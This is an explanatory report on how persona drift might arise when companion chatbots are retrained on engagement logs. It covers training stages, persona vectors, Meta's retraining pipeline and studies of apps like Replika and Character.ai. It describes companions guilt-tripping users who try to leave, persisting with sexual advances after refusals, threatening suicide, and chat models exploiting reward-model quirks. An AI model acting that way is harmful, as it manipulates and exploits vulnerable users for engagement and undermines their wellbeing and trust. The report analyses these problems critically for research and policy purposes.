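# How Persona Drift Arises When Companion Models Are Fine-Tuned on User Engagement Logs

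## What is a companion model, and what counts as persona drift?

A companion model is a language model that a company offers as a friend, partner or fictional character, and that people keep up a relationship with over weeks or months. Examples include Character.ai, Replika, Chai and Talkie, as well as the user-made characters that Meta hosts on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some companies retrain these models on engagement logs, which are stored conversations with a record of whether the user then replied, reacted with an emoji, asked for a different answer or left. Persona drift is a change in a model's character that neither the developer nor the user asked for. The concern is that retraining a model on whatever kept people talking could cause such drift, making the model dark, clingy or coercive.

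No published study appears to have traced that process in a working product from the logs to the changed character. The evidence comes from separate studies of real users, simulated users and laboratory fine-tuning, and researchers use "persona drift" to mean several different things.

### Where a persona comes from

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next. The writing has many authors and even more characters, so to continue a quarrel in a novel or a thread on a forum, the model has to capture how each party talks and what each one wants. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* calls these simulated characters personas, and compares talking about their psychology to talking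 about Hamlet's. Here, a persona is the stable pattern of traits, tone and aims that a model displays in conversation.

A model that has only been pretrained can produce many characters but has no default one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts such a model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

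That further training, known as post-training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies the developer has chosen. Next, people compare two or more replies to the same message and mark the best. The developer uses these judgments, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. In reinforcement learning, the original model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

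The difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning matters for drift. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model, word by word, towards text that somebody selected. Reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains, uses scores for whole replies to show which ones are better, without specifying what a good reply contains. The developer supplies the score and only later finds out which behaviour scores well. Lambert describes the score as at best a proxy for what the developer wants.

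Both stages of training shape how a model says things as well as what it says. Someone who writes in a panic about tomorrow's presentation could get a brisk instruction to practise and stop overthinking, or the same advice in a sympathetic paragraph. Post-training determines which reply the model tends to give. A model's default persona is the one it shows when nobody has assigned it a character. In most general-purpose products, this is a polite, helpful assistant.

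### What makes a model a companion

Companions and assistants are built on much the same technology. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta's social chat models began as Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model. They contrast assistant products, which are meant to be something like an all-knowing oracle, with social products, which are meant to offer engaging, human-like conversation.

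The most visible difference is the character description, a text that defines the role the model plays. At Meta it consists of a name, traits and instructions. For an invented companion named Mira, the description reads: "Mira is warm and easygoing. She runs a plant shop, likes old films and teases people gently." The software places this text before the conversation, and the model writes what Mira would plausibly write next. When a user signs off to meet friends, Mira answers: "Have fun! Tell me tomorrow if the karaoke happened."

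Mira is therefore distinct from the model that plays her. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* for the Chai app, where users can talk to many characters through a single chatbot. One set of weights may play a strict piano teacher, a vampire and Mira, so a change in the weights can affect all of them.

A companion also keeps up a relationship. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that people can form emotionally significant ties to an agent that persists and remembers, which a one-off exchange does not allow. American legislators have used similar criteria. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted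 questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes customer service bots and tools for research or office work. California's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), depends on whether a system meets a user's social needs and sustains a relationship across multiple interactions. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that twelve states had passed companion-bot laws by September 2026. Most of these laws cover only human-like bots that sustain relationships, but five cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

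Companion models also differ from assistants in how their success is measured. Irvine and colleagues count the average number of messages a user sends per session and the share of users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Nie and colleagues use two figures from a one-week test. Engagement breadth is the average share of the week's periods in which a user engages. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. None of these figures measures whether the user was better off for the conversation. A companion that settled a question in one message would lower them, even though an assistant that did the same would have done its job well.

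### Three routes to a changed character

What Mira writes next depends on the model's weights and on the text in front of the model, which has three parts: the character description, anything the software has carried over from earlier chats, and the current conversation. In symbols, the model draws its reply from a probability distribution

P(reply | description, memory, conversation; weights).

Suppose nobody edits the description. The character can still change, because the weights, the conversation and the memory can each change without it.

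Persona drift can mean a change in character caused by new weights. For example, a company retrains its companion model and releases the new version. A new user opens a first chat with the companion, Mira, talks about ferns for five minutes and says goodnight. Mira answers, "You always go just when I start to enjoy myself," though they have no history together. Given the same description and messages, the old version would have wished the user goodnight. *Objective Matters* (2026) uses the phrase in this sense, examining persona drift under fine-tuning with tests for the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. If retraining on engagement logs changes a companion's character, it does so by changing the weights.

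Persona drift can happen within **one long conversation**, while the model's weights stay the same. A user spends three hours telling Mira about a break-up, each reply builds on the last, and by the sixtieth exchange Mira is writing that friends never really listen and that the two of them need nobody else. In a new chat with no memory, Mira is easygoing again. Most of the recent literature is about this kind of drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a gradual move away from the provider's specified personality during an interaction.

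**Memory.** Many companions have a memory feature, software that stores facts or summaries from past chats and adds them to later ones. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps session summaries, records of particular episodes and a consolidated picture of the user. Some software also keeps a record of the character. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which concerns digital twins of users, describes a component that rewrites a stored persona record every ten turns by default, to keep the persona steady. It works from the existing record, the recent dialogue and a set of trait constraints, and adds newly expressed beliefs and commitments. But suppose that after the break-up conversation such a component writes "Mira is afraid that the user will leave." The next morning's chat starts with that line in the model's input, the model plays a frightened Mira, and there is more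 fear to record in the next summary. The change would not affect other users, and deleting the entry would undo much of it.

It therefore matters what the software is allowed to record. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a comparison of companion and assistant systems, describes one assistant that treats the user's statements as evidence but excludes its own claims, so that its guesses are not later treated as facts. Companion systems more openly keep a history of the relationship, and some systems keep a revisable memory about the agent itself.

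Drift by one route can lead to drift by another. If the user kept replying through those three hours, the conversation is logged as a success, and later training may build its tone into the model's weights.

Papers differ on the starting point from which they measure persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it as a progressive divergence from an assigned role, so a Mira who begins answering in numbered lists, like an office assistant, has drifted. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for a model that slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour uncharacteristic of its usual persona, and measures the model's distance from the default assistant. By that measure, the Mira who writes lists has moved back towards the starting point. For a companion, the character description is the sensible baseline because it records what people asked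 for. Both the lists and the clinging then count as drift, though only the clinging is very worrying.

### Changes that somebody asked for

A user might rewrite the description so that Mira is a jealous vampire who cannot bear goodbyes. When this Mira begs the user to stay until dawn, the model is following instructions. That may be unwise for some users, but it is not drift. The jealousy would count as drift if it continued after the user had restored the old description and cleared the memory, or if it appeared in the chats of people whose descriptions still made Mira easygoing.

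Anthropic compares the difference to that between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. The longer post behind that summary, also called *The persona selection model*, describes the idea in terms of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with a range of hypotheses about what sort of character it is playing, and each training example makes the hypotheses that would have predicted the reply more likely and the others less likely. To use invented numbers, suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that Mira is easygoing rather than clinging. In a training example, Mira pleads with a user who wants to log off, which a clinging character would do five times as often as an easygoing one. The odds fall to 9 to 5, and a second such example brings them to 9 to 25. If the user had asked for the pleading as part of a scene, an easygoing Mira would have been as likely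 to write it as a clinging one, so the odds would stay at 9 to 1. Training does not literally compute these odds, and Anthropic leaves open how complete the theory is, but it gives a reason why the same words can teach a model different things depending on whether anyone requested them.

A scripted retention message is not persona drift, though the two can look identical to users. For example, an app might show "Mira will miss you! Stay five more minutes?" whenever someone closes it. A product team wrote that message and ordinary code displays it, so the wording hardly varies and would stay the same if the model were replaced. But if such messages were included in the training logs, a later model might start writing its own.

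Companies also change personalities on purpose. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes character training, in which developers alter a model's weights to give it a stable personality they choose. Lambert notes that the same methods can instil any trait, including bad ones. If Mira's makers decide that the character should flirt and train the model on flirtatious examples assembled for that purpose, the result is a product decision they can answer for.

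The hard case falls between a deliberate choice and an accident. Mira's makers train her to prolong conversations, and she ends up making people feel guilty about leaving. This is still drift under the definition used here, because the makers specified only a measure of conversation length, though one could argue that they effectively asked for the trait. Calling it drift describes how the trait arose and excuses no one. Once the makers have seen the guilt-tripping in their own tests and released the model anyway, they have chosen the trait, and it is hard to keep calling it unrequested.

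### Personas as directions

Some methods look for drift in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. These methods treat each list as a point in space. A real list has thousands of entries, but if it had only two, each reply could be plotted as a dot on graph paper.

To find a direction for clinging, researchers prompt the model to write one batch of clinging replies and another of easygoing ones, then average the dots in each batch. Say that the clinging average is (4, 3) and the easygoing average (1, −1). Subtracting the second from the first gives an arrow, (3, 4), that points from easygoing to clinging. Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives an arrow of length one, (0.6, 0.8). Any reply at a point (x, y) now has a clinging score:

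score = 0.6x + 0.8y.

The easygoing average scores −0.2 and the clinging average scores 4.8. A new reply at (0.5, 2.5) scores 2.3, exactly halfway between them, although it lies well off the straight line joining the two averages. The score does not measure sideways distance from that line, which might reflect the topic, such as whether the reply is about ferns or films.

Such an arrow is called an activation direction, and one computed for a single named trait is a persona vector. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is another activation direction, running between the default assistant and many other characters. Researchers can measure a model's activations along a direction, for instance at every turn of a long chat. They can also push the activations along it, which is called steering. For example, adding the arrow (0.6, 0.8) to the easygoing average moves it to (1.6, −0.2) and raises its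 score from −0.2 to 0.8. If steering works, the text also shows more clinging.

This method assumes that traits correspond to directions, an idea that is well supported and that *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) introduces as the linear representation hypothesis. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that the correspondence is approximate and that steering does not work equally well everywhere. It proposes that reliability depends on how cleanly the two batches separate. If the clinging and easygoing dots on the graph paper overlap heavily, one can still draw an arrow between their averages, but the score of a single reply means little. The arrow also picks up any other difference between the batches. If the clinging examples happened to be longer, a high score may partly reflect the length of the reply.

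## What dark or coercive behaviour have companion apps shown, and is training to blame?

Companion apps have pressed users to stay when they tried to leave, kept making sexual advances after users refused, and sometimes insulted or threatened people. Researchers have documented this in screenshots, app reviews, interviews and tests of live products. Training on engagement logs may well have caused some of it, but no outsider has yet been able to separate the effect of that training from the effects of other possible causes: a scripted message, the character description, the user's own steering, the memory feature, or the general-purpose model the company started with.

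### Harmful replies in users' screenshots

The most detailed catalogue of such behaviour comes from r/replika, a Reddit forum where Replika users post pictures of their chats. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 users had posted between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers read 2,000 of them and listed 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the rest. In all, 29.3% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour.

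Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful instances, and almost half of that was sexual misconduct. Breaches of the unwritten rules of a relationship, which the researchers call relational transgressions, made up 25.9%. False information accounted for 18.7%, verbal abuse and hate for 9.4%, encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm for 7.4%, and privacy violations for 4.1%.

Coercion in the narrower sense was a small part of this. Domination and control made up 6.2% of the harmful instances, or about 1.8% of all the excerpts, and manipulation made up 3.5%, or about 1.0% of all the excerpts. In one example of control, a user asked whether to leave work early and Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. Manipulation ranged from emotional blackmail to coaxing people into buying virtual jewellery. These figures don't measure how often Replika behaved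 this way in ordinary use, since people post the chats that amuse or upset them. GPT-4o may also have labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than people did, since the human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or about 23%.

The most common relational transgression was disregard, at 13.2%. One user wrote that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied with a remark about it being Monday. Training for engagement seems unlikely to produce that reply. It looks more like a weak model failing to follow the conversation, so the total for "harmful behaviour" probably mixes failures with different causes.

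Users also provoked some of the behaviour they posted. Zhang and colleagues describe a popular challenge in which people handed Replika an imaginary weapon to see what it would do. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 screenshots from forums about Replika, Character.ai, Chai and similar apps, and found that the chatbots' emotional tone closely followed the user's. When a user wrote something sexual or violent, the chatbot played along roughly 60 to 70% of the time.

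Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts support this only for the first turn in a screenshot. At the second turn, 458 chatbots and 295 users produced extreme sexual content for the first time, and chatbots also outnumbered users on violence and harassment. Screenshots often start partway through a chat, so the first turn may not show who began the exchange. Steering by users explains some of the harmful behaviour, but only complete conversations could show how much.

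### Pressure to stay

Tests that researchers run themselves don't depend on what users choose to post. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four rounds of small talk with a companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each one was emotionally manipulative.

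Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which supports wellbeing, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which friends also do. Other replies hinted at a secret or a selfie to keep the user talking, or implied that the companion would suffer alone. In 50 replies, the companion used the language of restraint, for instance by seizing the user's arm in role-play.

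Each conversation in this audit was short and casual and began with a new account or a fresh chat, so memory, slow drift over a long conversation and deliberate steering can explain little of the result. The remaining possible explanations are scripts, character descriptions, the underlying model and the company's training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose at random from the popular characters on the screen, and some of those may have had descriptions that called for a jealous lover. If an app promotes the characters that hold people's attention, clingy characters may also rise to the front page without anyone changing the model's weights.

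Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, but it may differ from the other apps in its instructions, model and training all at once. Irvine and colleagues describe optimising Chai's replies for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of clinging farewells of the five apps other than Flourish. This is weak evidence against the training explanation, because the other four may train on user signals without saying so and the characters differed between apps. It does suggest that optimising for engagement doesn't always produce clinging farewells. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning.

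They also tested whether such farewells keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. Each received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from real apps in the audit. People who got the neutral farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing sent 3.60, and those whose companion wrote that it was grabbing them by the arm sent 1.59. The least effective tactic, a plea not to be abandoned, still raised the average to 0.93. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

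The analysis pointed to curiosity and anger as reasons people stayed, while enjoyment did not explain it. Many participants also seemed to be answering out of politeness. In a sample of conversations where participants had written back, about three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment, people read an exchange and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply and 74 after the reply with the grabbed arm. The "one more thing" reply made no significant difference.

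An engagement log may record only that the user replied. If a companion writes "No, you're not going" and the user answers "You can't stop me", the log shows a message sent after a goodbye, and training on that signal would reward the restraint. Training on whether people were still using the app a month later might penalise it, though perhaps not the curiosity hook. The experiments show that the incentive exists, but they cannot show that any app learned its farewells this way, because the researchers chose the test companion's replies beforehand.

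In longer relationships, the other explanations have to be considered again. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, nearly all of them aged 18 to 25. Twelve also selected excerpts from their chats and one provided a complete log, according to *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to describe the same participants. Participants described companions that ended almost every message with a question, demanded constant reassurance or acted jealous of a human partner.

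In the most alarming case, a woman's companion on Character.ai criticised what she wore and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the character on someone with a mental illness in a book, which the woman did not know. The model was most likely playing the part it had been given. If so, this was not persona drift, because the character's creator had asked for that character, even though the woman had not. But she also said that the companion had seemed like a gentleman at first, so the conversation itself, or the app's memory of it, could have made its behaviour worse. There is no way to tell without the character description and the full log.

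Other accounts from the interviews point to product design. One woman's companion would block her during arguments. She used up her free messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. The message limit was a business decision, whatever made the companion quarrelsome. Another woman received phone notifications asking why she was with someone else. Ordinary app software controls when notifications are sent, even if a language model writes them.

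When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so needy behaviour is not confined to apps built for companionship. The man's instructions, ChatGPT's memory or the model itself could each explain the reply.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly". Their interviews and excerpts are good evidence of what the companions wrote and how it felt to receive it. But the researchers had no company records, so they couldn't establish whether the companies designed the companions to behave that way.

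### Unwanted sexual advances

The case for blaming training is stronger for Replika's sexual advances, because the head of the company has commented on how it trained the model. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) began with 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800.

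That is about 2.3% of the negative reviews. The readers did not check the reviews that GPT-3.5 had passed over, so they may have missed some complaints. Nobody could check the complaints against the chats, but they are strikingly consistent. In 177 reviews, people said the advances were persistent, often continuing after they had objected. Another 85 described safeguards that failed. The chatbot flirted with users even after they had voted replies down, told it to stop, or set it to be a friend or a brother. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

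Replika began using OpenAI's GPT-2 in March 2020, gained access to the larger GPT-3 that June, and stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021. By August 2021, according to chief executive Eugenia Kuyda, the app was running its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that this change may have contributed to a rise in complaints.

Training on pooled user ratings could plausibly cause this behaviour. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who rate a flirtatious reply like it. A company that uses those ratings to train one shared model will make it more flirtatious with everybody, including a user who asked for a companion that acts like a brother, and that user's downvotes will have little effect. Zhang and colleagues report that some Replika users held a cruder version of this theory, blaming "toxic users" for training "toxicbots".

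The sharpest increases, however, came with changes to the product. In September 2022 Replika's avatars began sending selfies, and complaints surged. They peaked that December, at 2.97% of the month's reviews, when the company added erotic selfies for male avatars. In 93 reviews, people described flirtation that led to an offer of a paid subscription. At the seventh message, one reviewer's companion used what sounded like a sales script, saying it had missed them and prompting them to view blurred lingerie pictures.

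In early 2023, after the Italian data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, the company restricted erotic role-play and complaints fell sharply. The restriction could have suppressed sexual messages whether they came from training, a script or the original model, so the fall in complaints does not identify the cause. User feedback may have made the model more flirtatious, but the company was also selling flirtation, and the reviews cannot show how much either contributed.

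The problem also appeared outside Replika. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed argued with her companion on an app called Maoxiang about its habit of turning every subject to sex. It replied that sexuality was part of its nature. That answer could have come from the character's description, a memory of earlier intimacy or the model's training.

### The Setzer case

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had formed a romantic attachment to one of the company's chatbots, which played a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged that the company had released a dangerous product to children and that its chatbots had drawn her son into a sexualised and dependent relationship. She also sued Google, which had ties to the company.

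In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go forward. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no court ruled on whether the app contributed to the boy's death, and no trial made the company's training records public.

There is no serious doubt that the boy talked to the chatbot and became attached to it, but it is much less clear why it answered him as it did. The model was playing a fictional character in a romantic storyline, and the boy took part in the role-play over many conversations. Character.AI's own training may have made the chatbot more intense or more willing to continue, but the public evidence does not show this. The chat excerpts in the complaint were chosen to support one side's case, and they don't include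 the instructions or model version that produced them.

### Tracing an incident to its cause

One argument for blaming training is based on which apps the incidents happened on. In 2023 a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai that had reportedly encouraged him. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a study of models trained to win the approval of simulated users, cites Irvine and colleagues' work on Chai as a documented case of retraining a deployed model on its users' feedback. If other serious incidents turned out to have happened on apps known to train this way, it would be tempting to blame the training.

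We would expect this pattern if training on approval made companions manipulative, but also if most companion apps simply trained this way. For example, if eight in ten companion conversations take place on such apps, about eight in ten serious incidents would happen there even if the training had no effect. Nobody has published the share of conversations on these apps, or the rate of incidents per million conversations on apps that do and do not train on approval.

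Companion apps have other things in common. They offer emotional role-play, often with looser filters than a general assistant, and they attract some people who are lonely or very young and who talk for hours. A company that secretly trains on its logs is also wrongly counted among companies that don't. A death is a poor measure of a model's character because it can have many causes, and the public usually sees only fragments of what the chatbot wrote.

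Better evidence would have to come from records that companies hold.

| Possible cause | What would point to it | Records an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted design | Nearly identical wording across users, even after a change of model | Message templates, notification rules and the code that triggers them |
| Character description | The behaviour stops when the same model gets a neutral description | The full description and any hidden instructions in force that day |
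| User's steering | The behaviour follows the user's cues and is absent from other chats | The complete conversation, including edited and regenerated replies |
| Underlying model | The original model behaves the same way before the company trains it | The original model's exact version, and access to it |
| Memory | The behaviour stops when someone removes the stored entries | Every memory entry that the software added to the model's input |
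| Training on logs | The behaviour appears or grows in the version trained on them | Both versions of the model, the training data and the user signals |

With these records, an investigator could replay the incident. Models choose their words partly at random, so it would take several hundred replays to estimate how often the model writes a coercive reply. Suppose the model in use at the time does so in 30% of replays. The investigator then changes one thing at a time. If clearing the memory leaves the rate at 30%, memory was not responsible. If restoring the previous version of the model lowers the rate to 4%, something in the latest round of training caused the change.

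Even that would not show that the engagement logs were to blame, because a training round usually mixes several kinds of data. The company might have added romance novels or new examples of role-play at the same time. To isolate the effect of the logs, someone would have to repeat the training round on the earlier version, leaving out only the logs, and see whether the coercive replies still appeared. Only the company, or someone with its data and enough computing power, could do that.

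The causes can also work together. A character description may specify a jealous boyfriend, and training may have taught the model to play jealousy more harshly than the description requires. Removing either cause could then lower the rate of coercive behaviour, so an investigator who tested only one would blame it alone and miss the other's contribution.

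## How does a company turn chat logs into a new version of the model?

Meta has published one of the few detailed accounts of how a companion provider retrains its model. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built the first seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and released eight more by March 2025. Their account provides evidence from real users on how logs become new weights and how the new weights change people's use of the app. Nie and colleagues did not test whether the characters became clingier or more coercive.

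### From a conversation to a comparison

Suppose a user tells Mira, the easygoing plant-shop owner, that his sister is getting married on Saturday and he has nobody to take. Mira answers, he writes back, and the app stores the exchange with millions of others.

Meta can't train on all the chats. Software first filters them for safety and privacy, so a message containing somebody's home address should not get through. Another model then converts each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar prompts close together. Where many prompts cluster together, the software keeps a few and drops the rest. If thousands of people have complained about weddings in similar words, the software will probably drop this user's chat.

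The software then applies quotas. At least 10% of the sample must be opening turns, because Meta wants characters to make a good first impression, and no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations. Meta also balances languages, regions, conversation lengths and the purposes for which people chat. The 3% cap limits how much one popular character, such as a jealous boyfriend, can influence the model, but it would not limit the combined influence of many less popular characters with the same personality.

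If the wedding chat is kept, it may go to a trained annotator, who sees Mira's description, the conversation so far and two possible next replies, and marks the more engaging one. The replies come from different versions of the model, or from a model instructed to rewrite a reply. Annotators also flag replies that refuse a harmless request or repeat a stock phrase, and rewrite poor replies. Meta discards some pairs in which one reply is much longer or has many more emojis than the other, so that the reward model does not learn to prefer replies just for their length or emojis.

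In other annotation sessions, the annotator chats live with a character and chooses between two replies at every turn. In some sessions the annotator mildly provokes the character to see whether it keeps to its description. In chats of this kind, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. On a broader set of prompts, it fell from about 27% in the early versions to 16% in the last.

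This is fairly good evidence that training for engagement doesn't have to pull characters away from their descriptions. But Mira's description doesn't cover goodbyes. She could make people feel guilty about leaving and still run a plant shop, like old films and tease people gently, so a judge looking for broken instructions might pass her.

### Turning preferences into a score

Say the annotator has two replies to compare. In one, Mira writes, "Go alone and steal the best cake. I want a full report." In the other she writes, "I wish you'd stay in with me on Saturday instead." The annotator picks the cake. Meta trains its main reward model on such choices by reducing this quantity, called the loss:

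L = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ).

Here x is the chat model's full input, which consists of the app's general instructions, Mira's description and the conversation so far. The annotator chose reply a and rejected reply b. The reward model r gives each reply a number. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability that the annotator would choose a, and log is the natural logarithm.

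If the reward model gives the cake reply 1.2 and the plea to stay in 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the scores, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training will push the cake reply's score up and the plea's down. If the annotator had found the plea more engaging, training would have pushed the scores just as hard in the other direction.

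The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A higher score means that annotators would probably prefer that reply to a lower-scoring one in the same conversation, not that the reply is good in any absolute sense.

Meta calls this model pointwise, because it scores each reply separately. It also trains a pairwise model, which reads the two replies together, with the loss

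L = −[ t log σ( s(x, y₀, y₁) ) + (1 − t) log( 1 − σ( s(x, y₀, y₁) ) ) ].

In this formula, y₀ and y₁ are the two replies in random order, and s is a number that rises as the model rates y₀ more highly relative to y₁. The label t is 1 if the annotator preferred y₀ and 0 if they preferred y₁. Reinforcement learning uses only the pointwise scores. Meta uses both reward models to compare finished versions of the chat model, because a version that has learned to exploit the quirks of one may not do as well on the other.

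The scores are rough. By the end of 2024, the pointwise model agreed with annotators on 74.6% of pairs from stored conversations and 65.0% of pairs from live ones, where guessing would get 50%. One reason is that people disagree about what is engaging. When Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs, the model matched a randomly chosen annotator about 59 to 60% of the time, and training barely improved that. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised its accuracy from about 67% to 71%.

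Reward models also went out of date. On live-chat pairs collected after its training, a reward model was right only about 50 to 55% of the time, so Meta kept adding new judgments. What counted as an engaging reply could therefore change from one version to the next, although Meta tried to keep its annotator guidelines the same.

### What the user signals do

The wedding chat also contains evidence of what the user himself did. Meta experimented with five user signals:

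- whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of the reply
- whether he reacted to it with a "love" emoji
- whether he gave it a thumbs-up
- whether he gave it a thumbs-down
- whether he wrote explicit feedback about it

For most of these signals, Meta trained a separate, usually smaller model to read the conversation and a reply and predict whether the signal would follow. The ten-minute signal is the crudest because it counts an angry answer as a success and a user putting the phone down to call his sister as a failure.

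Meta ended up using only the ten-minute reply and the thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. The predictions had biases that a chat model could exploit, and after the twelfth version failed, Meta did not optimise them directly in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues' overview describes a combined reward that includes the signal models, but their more detailed discussion, which is probably the better guide to what Meta settled on, limits those models to ranking examples.

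The main reward therefore came from trained annotators. This protects the model from some of the noise in users' behaviour, but the annotators chose the more engaging reply and weren't asked which reply would leave the user better off. An annotator who enjoys drama could reward possessive replies from Mira without experiencing that possessiveness over time, as a user would.

### Writing the new version

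The software uses rejection sampling to make examples for the model to imitate. It takes the wedding chat up to the user's last message and leaves out Mira's reply. A model from Meta's pool then writes several new replies. The pool includes models with 405 billion weights, although the apps run only the faster 70-billion-weight versions. The software ranks the new replies using the reward model's scores and the signal models' predictions, and keeps the best one if it clears a minimum score.

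A simpler pipeline would select replies that kept people talking and train the model to reproduce them, so a clingy reply that kept one lonely user talking would be trained directly into the next version. Meta's method does not copy the logged reply, but clinginess could still enter if one of the new candidate replies were clingy and the reward model scored it highly. It could also enter through earlier messages in the conversation, because a model is more likely to write a needy message as Mira when the chat already contains three of them.

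Meta runs supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, using the selected replies from user traffic along with others from its internal test chats. It also adds safety examples, demonstrations of image generation and search, corrections for particular failures, and some of Llama's original training data. Each new version apparently starts from Llama rather than from the previous version. If so, an unwanted trait would pass between versions mainly through the data. An older model's habits appear in the logged conversations and in the candidate replies, and the reward model is trained on comparisons between such replies.

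Meta next applies a small amount of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a chosen reply more likely relative to a rejected one without needing a separate reward model. Meta uses it mostly to patch safety and style problems quickly.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which uses scores from the pointwise reward model. In GRPO, the method Meta came to prefer, the model writes several replies to the same logged conversation, and training compares each reply's score with the group's average. If four replies score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.7, the average is 0.8, so training makes the fourth more likely and the first two less likely, and has little effect on the third.

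A penalty discourages the model from becoming too different from a reference model. The reference is a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints (copies saved during training), so it changes too. The penalty may therefore do more to slow a change in character than to limit its eventual size.

Training optimises one reply at a time, without any information about how the user would have answered. The model therefore has little chance to learn a plan that unfolds over several messages, such as withdrawing affection and then restoring it. For the same reason, a reply can score highly for being charming in the moment even if the same charm would be exhausting after a month.

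The choice of training conversations affects how much users engage with the new model. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on chats with its latest model and the other on chats with earlier versions. In a test on users, engagement depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher for the model trained on the latest chats. A company that wants engagement therefore has a commercial reason to keep training on conversations that its most recent model has shaped.

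### Testing the new version on users

Before release, Meta compares each candidate with its predecessor and checks it for safety, false refusals, preachiness, repeated phrases and other faults. Nie and colleagues list no response measures for clinging, guilt-tripping or dependence. Meta also runs standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which show that training for conversation can change other abilities. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for Llama's own 70-billion-weight model.

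Users' behavior then strongly influences which versions Meta keeps. In an A/B test, Meta randomly assigns users to the new model or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. It compares the groups for seven days on engagement breadth (the average share of periods in which a user engages) and engagement depth (the average engagement among users who engaged).

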